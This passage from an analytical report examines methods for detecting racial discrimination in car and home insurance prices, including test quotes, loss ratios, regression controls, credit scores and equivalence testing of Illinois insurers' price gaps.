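Under the formula, the objection can explain a 30% gap only if residents of minority ZIP codes would be about 23% cheaper to insure, on the same roads, than residents of white ZIP codes with the same average loss. Lynch offers no evidence that they would be.

Some evidence from Missouri suggests the opposite. *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018), the Missouri Department of Insurance's review of the state's market, reports that 25.0% of insured cars were "non-preferred" in ZIP codes under 20% minority, compared with 37.8% in those over 80% minority. Insurers apply this label to drivers with past claims, traffic violations or other problems on their records, and charge them about 30% more. That difference alone would make the average driver in the heavily minority ZIP codes roughly 3% to 4% more expensive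 to insure, rather than cheaper. If so, the roads there are safer than the average loss suggests, and the study understates the gap.

This evidence covers one state and doesn't include mileage, which accounts for the difference in the industry's example. It also compares all ZIP codes, not just those with similar losses. The objection is therefore logically sound, and the repeat tests don't resolve it, but nobody has shown that drivers differ enough, in the right direction, to explain gaps of 10% to 30%.

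Lynch also complained that the study mostly ignored differences in policy limits, the most an insurer will pay on a claim. If drivers in minority areas buy lower limits, insurers pay less per claim and the area looks safer than it is, which would exaggerate the gap. Only California's capped figures account for this. His remaining criticisms were that a company's own losses may differ from the average and that some ZIP codes have few claims.

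Jafta and colleagues' later reanalysis of the same data puts the Chicago gap at 11% to 12% of the median premium, but it doesn't settle the dispute because it uses the same pooled losses.

### Loss ratios

Loss ratios avoid the problem of the unusual test customer because they compare claims with what the same drivers paid. If pricing were fair, each resident of ZIP code B would pay $100 and cost the insurer $100 in claims, while each resident of A would pay $200 and cost $200. The loss ratio would be 100% in both, so neither area would appear overcharged.

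The economist Gary Becker suggested in 1993 that tests for discrimination should look for differences in profit. An insurer that overcharges minority areas should have a lower loss ratio there, meaning that it pays out a smaller share of premiums in claims. If claims cost $200 per car everywhere and the insurer charges $300 in white areas and $330 in minority ones, the loss ratios are 67% and 61%.

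In *Race, Redlining, and Automobile Insurance Prices*, Harrington and Niehaus (1998) followed Becker's approach and compared loss ratios across Missouri ZIP codes. After controlling for residents' characteristics and the coverage they bought, they did not find lower loss ratios where the minority share was higher. They concluded that this was inconsistent with racial discrimination raising premiums relative to expected claims.

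Twenty years later, the Missouri Department of Insurance found that loss ratios rose with the minority share. For liability claims from 2011 to 2017, the results were:

| Minority share of ZIP code | Loss ratio |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 62.5% |
| 20% to 50% | 63.5% |
| 51% to 80% | 67.8% |
| Over 80% | 70.1% |

For each dollar of claims, drivers in the most heavily minority ZIP codes paid about 11% less than drivers in the whitest ones. But in a regression, minority share explained only about 1% of the variation in loss ratios between ZIP codes.

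Insurers have published their own comparison, with figures from the American Property Casualty Insurance Association. Lynch (2021), in *Rating Automobile Insurance*, a presentation to state legislators, gave these loss ratios without saying which years or types of coverage they include:

| | Minority neighborhoods | Other neighborhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Rest of Illinois | 57.2% | 58.5% |
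| Missouri | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Texas | 70.2% | 66.0% |

Only the rest of Illinois has a lower loss ratio in minority neighborhoods, and the difference is small, at 57.2% compared with 58.5% in other neighborhoods. If insurers there had charged minority neighborhoods 10% more for the same claims and expenses, the loss ratio in those neighborhoods would have been about 53%.

Splitting Illinois into Chicago and the rest of the state affects the result, however, because loss ratios are lower in Chicago for everyone. If Chicago supplied 70% of the premiums from the state's minority neighborhoods but only 10% of those from other neighborhoods, the statewide loss ratios would be 55.7% for minority neighborhoods and 58.0% for the others. That would suggest that minority neighborhoods pay about 4% more per dollar of claims. These premium shares are invented, and an auditor would need the real ones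 to describe the whole state. Insurers could reply that the split is right if doing business costs more in Chicago.

### Why a normal loss ratio can hide an overcharge

Expenses are the biggest difficulty. Suppose it costs $100 to sell and administer any policy, whatever the driver's risk. Drivers in an area with average claims of $120 should pay $220, which gives a loss ratio of 55%. Drivers in an area with average claims of $290 should pay $390, which gives 74%. If the insurer adds an unjustified $30 in the second area, the loss ratio there falls only to 69%, still well above the first area's 55%. Drivers in a high-cost area can therefore be overcharged even if the area's loss ratio is high.

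Missouri's figures by territory fit this explanation. Between the lowest and highest tenths of location factors, claims per car rose from $121 to $291, while the average premium for a standard level of coverage rose from $245 to $399. The loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 65.9%. The Missouri Department of Insurance treats the higher loss ratio as evidence that insurers don't overcharge in expensive territories, but a flat cost per policy would produce it too. Claims are generally high in Missouri's heavily minority urban areas, so the same problem affects the comparison by race.

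The mix of coverage can distort loss ratios in the opposite direction. A flat cost takes up a larger share of the premium on a cheap policy than on an expensive one. If drivers in minority areas buy more minimum coverage, their loss ratios will be lower even at fair prices.

Companies also aim for different profits. According to NAMIC, a 1997 report by the Center for Economic Justice, an advocacy group, found that Texas companies specializing in high-risk drivers paid out 63 cents in claims per premium dollar, compared with 73 cents at ordinary rate-regulated companies. Drivers in ZIP codes at least 80% minority were two to three times as likely to have a high-risk insurer or the state's plan of last resort as drivers in ZIP codes at most 10% minority, even at the same income. NAMIC objected that the report hadn't considered other reasons for the low loss ratio. That objection is reasonable,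 but it applies equally when the industry uses high loss ratios to show that prices are fair.

Drivers whom insurers refuse, or who can't afford a policy, don't appear in the figures. Suppose half the drivers in an area cost $100 each in claims and half cost $200, and an insurer charges all of them $250, for a loss ratio of 60%. If the $100 drivers decide the price isn't worth paying and leave, the ratio rises to 80%, although the insurer hasn't lowered its price. The Missouri Department of Insurance estimated that 24.3% of vehicles in the city of St. Louis were uninsured, compared with 13.7% statewide. It had no data on how insurers decide whom to accept.

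NAMIC also argues that a company overcharging one group should lose those customers to rivals. The Missouri market gives this some support, since the four largest insurers had a smaller share of the business in ZIP codes over 80% minority (46.9%) than in those under 20% minority (54.2%). But the heavily minority ZIP codes had fewer than half as many agents per resident, so people there may have found it harder to compare prices unless they shopped online.

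Yinger (2004), in *Pricing, Performance, and Discrimination in Home Insurance*, raises a different problem, which remains even with perfect records of every policy. Suppose two groups of customers look identical on everything an insurer records, but minority customers cost $110 on average and white customers $100 because of something the insurer can't see. If the insurer uses race to charge them $110 and $100, both groups have the same loss ratio. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and Yinger says civil rights law forbids pricing by race even when race helps predict losses. Comparing prices with actual losses can't detect it, because the losses already include the difference between the groups.

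Yinger recommends comparing prices with predicted losses instead. The auditor first estimates how losses depend on race and each factor the insurer uses, then predicts every customer's loss with race set to the average for all customers. If the two groups in the example are the same size, the prediction is $105 for everyone, and the $10 difference in price is no longer hidden. This method requires records of individual policies, including all the factors the insurer used to set the price, so an outsider with only ZIP code totals can't use it.

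Yinger also questions Harrington and Niehaus's controls. They included residents' characteristics because the cost of handling claims may vary from place to place. He accepts this reason but points out that they couldn't test whether those characteristics affect such costs. If the characteristics don't, controlling for them may hide part of the relationship between race and price.

### How both comparisons can be right

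In Missouri, 21 of 25 companies quoted the test customer more than 10% extra in risky minority ZIP codes, yet insurers paid out more per premium dollar (a higher loss ratio) in heavily minority areas than in white ones. The Missouri Department of Insurance wrote that ProPublica "got the analysis entirely wrong" and said a separate critique was under review at a journal. Both calculations can be correct, because the test quotes are prices for one kind of driver, while the loss ratio covers all insured drivers.

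Suppose two ZIP codes have equally dangerous roads and the same mix of drivers. Half the drivers in each are careful, and there are no expenses:

| | Expected claims | Price in West | Price in East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers | $150 | $150 | $180 |
| Other drivers | $250 | $250 | $220 |
| Average | $200 | $200 | $200 |

The loss ratio is 100% in both places. A test quote for a careful driver is 20% higher in East, even though careful drivers have the same average loss there. Both measures are correct, because careful drivers in East pay too much, as the quote shows, while the loss ratio covers all drivers in East, who as a group do not.

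This could happen even if the insurer didn't intend to treat East differently. A location factor should measure the danger of a place, not the habits of its residents. If an insurer separates the two badly, the location factor will include part of the cost of risky drivers, and their careful neighbors will pay for it. The larger share of non-preferred drivers in Missouri's minority ZIP codes makes this plausible. A careful driver with excellent credit, like the study's main test customer, would then be overcharged.

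The Missouri comparisons also cover different places, because the quotes come from ZIP codes with average losses above $250, while the loss ratios include every ZIP code. The count of 21 weights small and large companies equally, but large companies dominate the pooled loss ratio.

Each method partly makes up for a weakness in the other. Comparing quotes at the same average loss removes the distortion from a flat cost per policy, since that cost is the same on both sides. Comparing claims with actual premiums removes the distortion from an unusual test customer. A regulator could combine these advantages by comparing the average premiums actually paid in ZIP codes with similar losses. Yinger gives a regression that does this:

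*price = a + b × loss + c × M + d × (loss × M)*

Here *M* is minority status or, for area data, the minority share. The constant *a* accounts for a flat cost per policy, and *b* is how much the price rises with each dollar of losses. A positive *c* means a flat surcharge where the minority share is higher, and a positive *d* means a larger markup on each dollar of losses there. The regression still can't detect statistical discrimination, and ZIP codes with few claims would need an adjustment for chance.

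### Territories drawn from risk alone

Prices that follow risk perfectly could still be higher in minority areas. In Missouri, the average location factor of nine insurers with 65% of the market rose with the minority share of a ZIP code's population. Using a fitted line, the Missouri Department of Insurance estimated that the factor was about 1.29 in an all-white ZIP code and 2.27 in an all-minority one, or 77% higher. To find out whether the difference was avoidable, the department drew its own territories without using race.

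It first predicted how often drivers in each ZIP code would have liability claims, based on residents' age, gender and socioeconomic characteristics, and on the share of non-preferred drivers. It treated the difference between actual and predicted claims as the risk of the place itself. Then it grouped nearby ZIP codes with similar differences into 33 territories.

The territories still divided people by race. Territories with more minority residents tended to have more place risk, which the department attributed to heavy traffic in city centers. It concluded that any method based only on geographic risk would produce territories that "significantly segregate along racial/ethnic lines".

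On the fitted line, a territory that is 80% minority has about 5 more claims per 100 cars a year than one with no minority residents. After the department removed the part it could predict from residents' characteristics, the difference was about 2.5. Missouri insurers that based territory prices on risk would therefore probably charge minority areas more, but these figures don't show that the difference has to be as large as the one in insurers' actual location factors.

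The split between the effects of people and place is also uncertain, and the department calls the method "somewhat speculative". Poverty and heavy traffic often occur in the same neighborhoods, so removing the effect of residents' socioeconomic characteristics may remove some of the effect of the roads. The remaining difference may also include habits that the department couldn't measure, such as how far people drive.

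## Adjusting for other features of an area

Minority and white ZIP codes differ in many ways besides their claims. *Appendix C*, the methods appendix to the Consumer Federation of America's home insurance study, gives an average of 471 housing units per square mile in white ZIP codes, 1,518 in Black ones and 1,956 in Hispanic ones. If insurers charge more in dense places, prices will be higher in minority ZIP codes even if race plays no part in them. Auditors therefore control for features such as density, income, housing age and weather risk, which means comparing ZIP codes that are alike in those respects.

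Few ZIP codes match on everything, so auditors usually fit a regression such as

*price = a + b × M + c × D*

where *M* is 1 for a minority ZIP code and 0 for a white one, and *D* is density. The regression estimates *b*, the price gap between minority and white ZIP codes of the same density, and *c*, how much the price rises with density. If no white ZIP code is as dense as the minority ones, the regression has to guess what such a place would pay by extending a straight line.

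### Leaving a feature out

An auditor who omits density gets a different gap:

*gap without the control = b + c × (average D in minority ZIP codes − average D in white ZIP codes)*

The second part is omitted-variable bias. It equals the effect of density on price multiplied by the difference in density between the two kinds of ZIP code. If either is zero, leaving density out causes no bias.

In this invented state, an insurer charges $1,200 in dense ZIP codes and $1,000 elsewhere, whoever lives there:

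| | Dense | Not dense | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ZIP codes | 8 | 2 | $1,160 |
| White ZIP codes | 10 | 30 | $1,050 |

The insurer charges $200 more in dense ZIP codes, and 80% of minority ZIP codes are dense compared with 25% of white ones. The average price is therefore $110 higher in minority ZIP codes (200 × 0.55), even though *b*, the amount the insurer adds in minority ZIP codes, is zero. Comparing dense ZIP codes only with other dense ones removes this gap. If the insurer also added $30 in every minority ZIP code, the raw gap would be $140 and the adjusted gap would be $30.

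Failing to adjust for a feature of an area can also hide a racial gap in prices. In North Carolina, home insurance quotes are 32% lower in Black ZIP codes than in white ones before any adjustment. Maps in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) show that the state's coast is whiter than the inland east. Insurers probably charge more on the coast because of hurricanes, so an auditor who didn't adjust for hurricane risk could miss a surcharge in Black ZIP codes.

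### Controlling for too much

Adding a control can also be a mistake if the control is one of the reasons a group pays more. Credit scores are the clearest example. The Consumer Federation of America's *Home Insurers Care More About Consumers’ Credit Score than Disaster Risk* (2025) reports that a typical homeowner with a low score pays nearly $2,000 more a year for insurance than an otherwise identical neighbor with a high score. The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* reports that the Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2007 that credit-based car insurance pricing probably makes Black and Hispanic customers pay relatively more.

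Sandy and colleagues found an average credit score of 648 in the North Carolina ZIP codes with the smallest white shares and 708 in those with the largest. Suppose an insurer charges $1,500 plus $5 for each point a customer's score is below 750, and nobody scores above 750. The average bill is then $2,010 in the first group of ZIP codes and $1,710 in the second. Controlling for credit scores removes this $300 gap from the estimate, although residents of the less white ZIP codes still pay $300 more on average.

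If the price gap is zero after controlling for credit scores, people with the same score pay the same price, but residents of minority areas may still pay more overall. According to Sandy and colleagues, courts test for disparate impact by asking first whether a policy falls disproportionately on a protected group, then whether the company has a legitimate justification, and finally whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. An auditor who controls for credit scores at the start never measures the price gap that the company would have to justify.

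Test quotes control for credit score because the invented customer's score never changes. *Redlined* therefore leaves out any extra amount minority homeowners pay because of lower scores. Cornelissen and colleagues give this as one reason to think the true gap is larger than their estimate.

Whether to control for income is a harder question, and *Redlined* doesn't do so. According to CNHI's *Homeowners of color pay higher insurance costs*, Douglas Heller, a co-author of the report, suggested that insurers may offer lower rates in richer communities where they hope to sell other products. If he is right, controlling for income would shrink the racial gap without showing that risk justifies any of it. But without that control, the study can't distinguish a penalty on minority areas from a penalty on poor ones.

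### Area averages and individual customers

Controlling for a ZIP code's average credit score doesn't control for each customer's own score. An auditor may know every customer's race and bill, but only the average score in each ZIP code. If minority customers in one ZIP code average 650 and their white neighbors average 710, the insurer above charges the minority customers $300 more. The control has the same value for everyone in the ZIP code, so it can't account for any of that difference. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the insurer charges minority customers more than white customers with the same credit score.

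Controlling for a ZIP code's average score also ignores how scores are spread out. Suppose an insurer adds $1,000 for anyone who scores below 620. In a ZIP code where everyone scores 690, nobody pays the surcharge. In a ZIP code where half the residents score 580 and half score 800, the average score is also 690, but the average surcharge is $500.

An area control has a different meaning with test quotes. Every house quoted in *Redlined* is 20 years old, while the typical house in a white ZIP code is about 48. Controlling for local housing age allows for the possibility that insurers charge more for a fairly new house when the houses around it are old, perhaps because fire spreads more easily. But the typical house is also 48 years old in Hispanic ZIP codes and 50 in Black ones, so by the formula above, housing age can't explain much of the national gap.

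### The three models in *Redlined*

The 216,151 test quotes average $3,184 a year in white ZIP codes, $3,684 in Black ones and $4,134 in Hispanic ones. To see how much of the difference other features explain, Cornelissen and colleagues ran three regressions on all 32,978 ZIP codes, labeled by largest group and weighted by households. They used the logarithm of the premium, which makes the gaps percentages:

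| | Controls added at this step | Black ZIP codes | Hispanic ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | None | +16% ($500) | +30% ($950) |
| Model 1 | State | +12% ($382) | +9% ($287) |
| Model 2 | Expected weather losses | +15% ($478) | +14% ($446) |
| Model 3 | Housing age, density, claim frequency, cost per claim | +10% ($318) | +11% ($350) |

The state control makes the biggest difference. It is a random intercept, which gives each state its own baseline price and pulls that baseline toward the national average where the state has little data. With about 650 ZIP codes per state, the pull should usually be slight. The Hispanic gap falls from 30% to 9% because many Hispanic ZIP codes are in expensive states such as Florida and Texas.

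The models give each state its own baseline but apply the same racial gap everywhere, although the unadjusted figures suggest that the gap varies widely by state. Quotes in Hispanic ZIP codes are 58% higher than in white ones in Florida but 6% lower in Texas, and in 10 of the 17 states with enough Hispanic ZIP codes to compare, the gap is 6% or less. For Black ZIP codes, the gap is 74% in Michigan and 57% in Pennsylvania but no more than 22% anywhere else, and in seven states it is negative. The final 10% and 11% are averages across states with these very different gaps.

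In Model 2, both gaps grow. If higher expected losses raise premiums, the omitted-variable formula implies that minority ZIP codes tend to have lower expected weather losses than white ones in the same state. That may be true, but the difference may also come partly from how losses are measured. The measure, from the federal disaster agency FEMA, is a dollar total for a whole census tract and averages $442,608 a year in white ZIP codes. A tract of expensive houses has a higher total than a tract of cheap ones facing the same storms, but the test house costs $350,000 to replace in both. If property is worth more in white areas, the control overstates the risk to the test house there and so exaggerates the racial gap.

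The claims figures in Model 3 have other weaknesses. They come from a Treasury office that collected records for 2018 to 2022, and they are missing for 23% of the ZIP codes. Cornelissen and colleagues imputed the missing values. For each one, the method finds ZIP codes with similar predicted figures and uses the actual figure from one of them. The researchers did this 25 times and pooled the results.

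The imputation works if ZIP codes with missing claims resemble the ones used to fill in their values. Some states didn't take part in the data collection, so their figures must come from other states. Brookings' *Homeowners Insurance in an Era of Climate Change* notes that the data also exclude ZIP codes below a minimum count. Insurance Journal (2025) reported NAIC's warning that conclusions from the dataset would be "incomplete and misleading". Rerunning Model 3 on only the ZIP codes with real claims data would show how much the imputation affects the results.

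Multiplying claim frequency by cost per claim gives a rough idea of how much of the gap in quotes the claims data can explain. Insurers paid about $1,280 per policy in Black ZIP codes, $1,065 in Hispanic ones and $1,040 in white ones. Compared with white ZIP codes, payouts per policy were about 23% higher in Black ZIP codes, where quotes are 16% higher. In Hispanic ZIP codes, payouts were only about 3% higher, but quotes are 30% higher. However, five years of claims are a poor guide to hurricane risk, because a ZIP code can go decades without a hurricane.

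The claims are also for the houses people own, while the quotes are for a $350,000 test house. The average claim is smaller in Black ZIP codes ($16,176) than in white ones ($18,989), perhaps because the houses are cheaper. If so, damage to the test house in a Black ZIP code would cost more than the average claim there, and its quote would look too high for the risk. Insurers raised a similar objection to ProPublica's comparison of car insurance quotes with average losses.

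### City, countryside and coast

A separate baseline for each state does not adjust for differences within a state. If all 50 ZIP codes in the density example were in one state, Model 1 would still show the whole $110 gap. In Michigan, Model 1 compares Detroit with farming towns hundreds of miles away as well as with Ann Arbor.

Model 3 adds density, but it assumes that density has the same percentage effect on premiums in every state. In Florida, distance from the coast may matter much more. Density also doesn't measure crime, the quality of the fire service, local repair costs or how often homeowners sue their insurers. An auditor could remove many of these differences by giving each metropolitan area its own baseline, but this would also remove any overcharge that applies to an entire metropolitan area with many minority residents.

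Florida's insurance regulator denied that racial discrimination causes the differences. In a statement quoted in WPTV's *Study finds Hispanic homeowners in Florida pay 58% more for insurance* (2026), it attributed them to hurricanes, flood zones, replacement costs, housing age, and litigation or claims history. The test quotes already hold the replacement value and age of the house fixed, and standard home policies don't cover floods. But hurricanes and litigation are plausible explanations, since many of Florida's Hispanic ZIP codes are in and around Miami and the 58% figure doesn't adjust for either factor. Neither the regulator's statement nor the study shows how much of the gap they explain.

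The Insurance Information Institute similarly argued in Inside Climate News' *As Extreme Weather Worsens, Black and Hispanic Homeowners Are Paying More* that many of the communities face more catastrophes or higher rebuilding costs. CNHI reported that NAMIC objected to using third-party quotes instead of what homeowners actually pay. Actual bills would reflect the credit scores and older houses that the quotes leave out, but they would also mix differences between places with differences between houses and policies.

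In its study's appendix, the Consumer Federation of America asks what is causing the remaining gap, if not race or the risks in its models. One possibility, suggested by Joe LaBriola, a University of Michigan researcher who wasn't involved in the study, is that fewer insurers compete in some Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. Weak competition would raise prices even if risk were the same and no insurer considered race. The adjusted gaps of 10% and 11% are a good reason to ask insurers for their own estimates of risk, but they don't measure the effect of race on prices.

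### A ZIP code's racial share beside individual credit records

Sandy and colleagues could control for individuals' own records because they had credit scores and credit histories for 497,949 people in North Carolina in March 2010, though not their race. The scores came from VantageScore, a company that keeps its formula secret but publishes the kinds of information it uses. Thirteen measures of credit history, such as the share of accounts always paid on time, explained 75% of the variation in scores.

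The researchers then added the racial make-up of each person's ZIP code to the regression. Among people with the same measured credit history, the predicted score fell by 0.22 points for each extra percentage point of Black residents. It was 9.2 points lower in a ZIP code that is 45.2% Black than in one that is 3.5% Black, on a scale from 300 to 850. The difference was 8.7 points when they used the racial make-up of mortgage applicants instead of residents. The regression still explained 75% of the variation, so racial make-up added almost nothing to its accuracy.

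The drop of 9.2 points is much smaller than the 60-point difference between the least white and whitest ZIP codes, although the two comparisons group ZIP codes differently. Credit histories seem to account for most of the 60-point difference. In the least white ZIP codes, for instance, an average of 7% of a person's accounts had at some point gone seriously unpaid, compared with 3% in the whitest.

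The 9.2 points also probably don't reflect any use of race. If VantageScore calculates scores only from credit records, two people with identical records must get identical scores wherever they live. A perfect set of controls would therefore reduce the effect of racial make-up to zero. But the thirteen measures leave out some details of those records, such as how recently someone missed a payment, and any omitted detail that differs between Black and white ZIP codes can show up as an effect of racial make-up.

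Sandy and colleagues read the result as some evidence of lower scores for Black consumers, but the problem of ecological inference applies here too. Extrapolated, the regression predicts scores 22 points lower in an all-Black ZIP code than in an all-white one. The regression would look the same whether Black consumers scored lower than their white neighbors or everyone in a ZIP code scored the same and only the ZIP codes differed.

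Leaving race out of a model can also cause omitted-variable bias, because a credit measure related to race can partly stand in for it. A Colorado regulator told The Markup that one way to detect this is to add race to the model and see what changes. Sandy and colleagues, who didn't know anyone's race, instead refitted their regression in 71 ZIP codes where at least 97.1% of mortgage applicants were white. They then used it to predict scores in the ZIP codes with the highest Black shares. The average prediction was 658.7, compared with 658.9 from the regression on everyone.

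They concluded that the credit measures were unlikely to be standing in for race. But both regressions predict the score, not whether people repaid their debts. If VantageScore gives a measure too much weight because that measure is linked to race, it gives it the same weight in white ZIP codes, and both regressions will reproduce the error. Detecting that error would require records of who repaid.

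## Testing whether a price gap is statistically sound

Auditors usually report a price gap with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if they repeated the study on new samples. Chance could easily produce a $40 gap if the standard error is $40, but would be very unlikely to produce one that large if the standard error is $5.

Test quotes have no obvious source of chance. The same customer at the same address gets the same price every time, and there is little left to sample when an audit covers nearly every ZIP code, as *Redlined* did with its 32,978.

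### What could vary

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, consider a researcher who has data on all 50 states and wants to know how the average differs between two kinds of state. The data give the exact answer, so the standard error should be zero. The same applies to an auditor who has one company's quote for every ZIP code and wants to know how much more the company charges the test customer in minority ZIP codes.

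A standard error makes sense again if the auditor wants to draw conclusions beyond those quotes. The auditor could treat the ZIP codes as a random draw from a larger, imaginary set, or ask what the company would have charged if a ZIP code's racial make-up had been different. Nobody observes that price, so the answer is uncertain even with a quote for every ZIP code. The second approach suits a minimum wage, which a state could have set differently. Nobody assigns racial make-up to ZIP codes, so an auditor would have to assume that it is as good as random after accounting for the controls.

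Huang and Hooker treat the ZIP codes as a random draw. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) explains that, under this assumption, an estimate can vary from sample to sample even if the price in each ZIP code is fixed. Suppose a company quotes $100, $110 and $140 in ZIP codes with average losses of $100, $200 and $300. A straight line through the first two quotes rises by $10 for each extra $100 of losses, while a line through the last two rises by $30. The slope depends on which ZIP codes are in the sample because the auditor is fitting a straight line to a curve.

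If the set of ZIP codes is fixed, that source of variation disappears. *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator* (2011) shows that in this case the formula Huang and Hooker recommend overstates the standard error, because the mismatch between the line and the curve is the same in every sample.

The standard error, however it is calculated, doesn't account for the test customer's peculiarities or the use of pooled losses from 2012 to 2014 to explain quotes from 2017. So an auditor can estimate a gap very precisely and still be wrong about its cause.

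### Robust standard errors

The usual formula assumes that quotes scatter around the fitted line by the same amount everywhere. Robust standard errors drop this assumption. For a simple comparison of two averages, with no controls, the two formulas are

*usual: √[s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]*

*robust: √[s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀]*

Here *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of minority and other ZIP codes, *s₁* and *s₀* are the standard deviations of quotes within each group, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation.

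Illinois has 104 minority ZIP codes and 819 others in the data. If quotes have a standard deviation of $60 in the minority ZIP codes and $30 in the rest, the usual formula gives a standard error of $3.61 for the price gap, and the robust one gives $5.98. If the standard deviations are swapped, the usual formula gives $5.98 and the robust one $3.61. The usual formula's estimate of the scatter comes mostly from the 819 ZIP codes, although the 104 contribute most of the uncertainty in the gap.

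Huang and Hooker use a robust standard error called HC3, which also allows for ZIP codes whose unusual characteristics pull the fitted line toward them. Across 34 Illinois insurers, the robust standard error of the minority gap ranged from 0.685 to 1.775 times the usual one. The two differed by more than 15% for 14 companies. The usual standard error was too large for some companies and too small for others, so an auditor can't correct it by adding a safety margin. The choice between them didn't affect whether a gap was detectable in this dataset, because every company's gap was many times its standard error.

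### Testing whether a gap is small enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the true gap could be zero. It will detect a gap of 1% if there is enough data, but it may miss a gap of 10% if there is too little, and the company can then present the result as proof that no gap exists. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) raised this dependence on sample size when it commented on Colorado's draft rule for life insurers.

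Huang and Hooker propose an equivalence test, a method that drug regulators use to check that two products work alike. The auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest gap that would be acceptable, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true gap in 90% of repeated samples. With a tolerance of 5% in either direction, there are three verdicts:

- Pass, if the whole interval is within the tolerance, such as 1% to 3%.
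- Fail, if the whole interval is outside it, such as 8% to 12%.
- Insufficient information, if the interval crosses the limit, such as 2% to 9%.

A company passes only if the data show that its price gap is small. Huang and Hooker think the company should bear the burden of proof because it controls the pricing system. They suggest collecting more data when the verdict is "insufficient information". That works for a sample of customers, but an auditor who already has every ZIP code in a state can't collect more of them.

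They also want auditors to fix the tolerance and all other choices before looking at the prices. That would prevent the problem described earlier with Progressive's quotes in California, where the verdict changed with the cutoff used to define a minority ZIP code.

The tolerance comes from the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, the life insurance draft described earlier, which sets out a sequence of tests. An insurer first checks whether premiums per $1,000 of coverage differ by estimated race, with a p-value below 0.05. If they do, it checks whether the difference is at least 5% of the average. The insurer must look for the variables responsible only if the difference is that large.

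Huang and Hooker applied the 5% limit to car insurance. The average quote in their data is $370, which gives a tolerance of $18.51 (they evidently used an unrounded average). They also required the ratio of prices in minority ZIP codes to prices in other ZIP codes to be between 0.80 and 1.25. In one place they attribute the 0.80 to Colorado, but Colorado's draft contains no such ratio, and the figure comes from employment discrimination law.

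No Illinois car insurer has to meet either limit, and Colorado hasn't made them binding on its own insurers. Colorado extended its rules on governing pricing models to car insurers in October 2025 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). But it had not adopted any standards for quantitative testing when it reissued its guidance on June 10, 2026 (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*).

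### The Illinois verdicts

Huang and Hooker used ProPublica's quotes for its main test customer in 923 ZIP codes. For each company they fitted

*log(price) = a + β × M + φ × log(average loss) + c × Chicago*

where *M* is 1 in a minority ZIP code and *Chicago* is 1 inside the city. Raising *e* to the power *β* gives the ratio of prices in minority ZIP codes to prices in other ZIP codes, at the same average loss and on the same side of the city boundary.

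All 34 companies failed. The ratios ranged from 1.09 to 1.43, which Huang and Hooker convert to gaps of $34 to $158 a year.

Garrison, the company with the smallest gap, still fails the test. Its *β* is 0.087, so its ratio is 1.09, well within the range of 0.80 to 1.25. But 9.1% of $370 is about $34, and the limit is $18.51. With a standard error of 0.010, the 90% interval runs from about $27 to $40, entirely above the limit.

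The 5% limit decides every one of these verdicts. A company that keeps its gap within 5% has a ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, so it meets the ratio condition automatically. Applied separately, the two limits give very different results:

| Tolerance | Pass | Insufficient information | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Gap within 5% of the average price | 0 | 0 | 34 |

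Nine of the intervals are entirely above the upper ratio limit, which is 0.223 on the logarithmic scale, and eight cross it, although Huang and Hooker write that none comes near it. The published intervals are labeled 90% but are 80% intervals, because they extend about 1.28 standard errors on each side instead of 1.645. Widening them to 90% doesn't change any of the counts in the table.

The percentages are a better basis for comparing companies than the dollar figures. Huang and Hooker calculate the dollar figures by multiplying each company's percentage gap by the $370 average for all companies, not by the company's own average. If Garrison's quotes averaged $250, its gap would be about $23.

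### Does the risk coefficient move?

Huang and Hooker's second test checks for proxy discrimination, in which a variable in a pricing rule stands in for race. They run the regression without the minority label, then with it, and compare the coefficient on average loss, *φ*. If average loss was picking up part of a racial difference in prices, *φ* should shrink once the label accounts for that difference directly. For Farmers Automobile, *φ* fell by 22.2%.

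To judge whether such a shift could be chance, an auditor needs its standard error. The formula that Huang and Hooker call standard treats the two estimates of *φ* as independent and adds their variances. But both regressions use the same quotes, so the estimates rise and fall together, and the difference between them varies much less than either one:

*variance of the shift = variance of first + variance of second − 2 × covariance*

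Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.02 and their correlation is 0.99. The standard error of the shift between them is 0.0028, but treating the estimates as independent gives 0.028. That error would make a highly significant shift of 0.01 look statistically insignificant.

None of the 34 companies had a significant shift with the independence formula, but all 34 did with Huang and Hooker's formula, which made the standard errors 92% smaller on average. They flagged the 16 companies where *φ* moved by more than 10%, a threshold they describe as their own judgment. At 12%, they would have flagged six.

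They are right to include the covariance, which an auditor would need even if prices were random. However, their formula for the variances uses the prices themselves, while an ordinary robust formula uses residuals, the differences between actual and fitted prices. If a company quotes $400 everywhere, its *φ* is zero with or without the minority label, whichever ZIP codes are in the sample. The shift is then always zero and so is its true standard error, but the published formula gives a positive one. The exact significance levels are therefore unreliable.

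### Why the two tests are not separate evidence

There is a more basic problem, which remains even with a correct standard error. The omitted-variable formula used earlier for density applies here too, with the minority label as the variable left out:

*shift in φ = β × k*

The constant *k* is the coefficient on average loss in a regression of the minority label on average loss and the Chicago indicator. That regression depends only on the ZIP codes, not on prices, so *k* should be the same for all 34 companies.

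The published figures confirm this. The calculation isn't in Huang and Hooker's paper, but it needs only the numbers in their appendix. Multiplying a shift's test statistic by its standard error recovers the shift, and dividing that by *β* gives *k*. The result is between 0.091 and 0.094 for every company, and rounding can explain the differences. Five of them are:

| Company | Minority coefficient (*β*) | Shift in *φ* | Shift ÷ *β* | *φ* before adding the label | Relative shift | Flagged |
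|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers Automobile | 0.294 | 0.027 | 0.092 | 0.12 | 22.2% | Yes |
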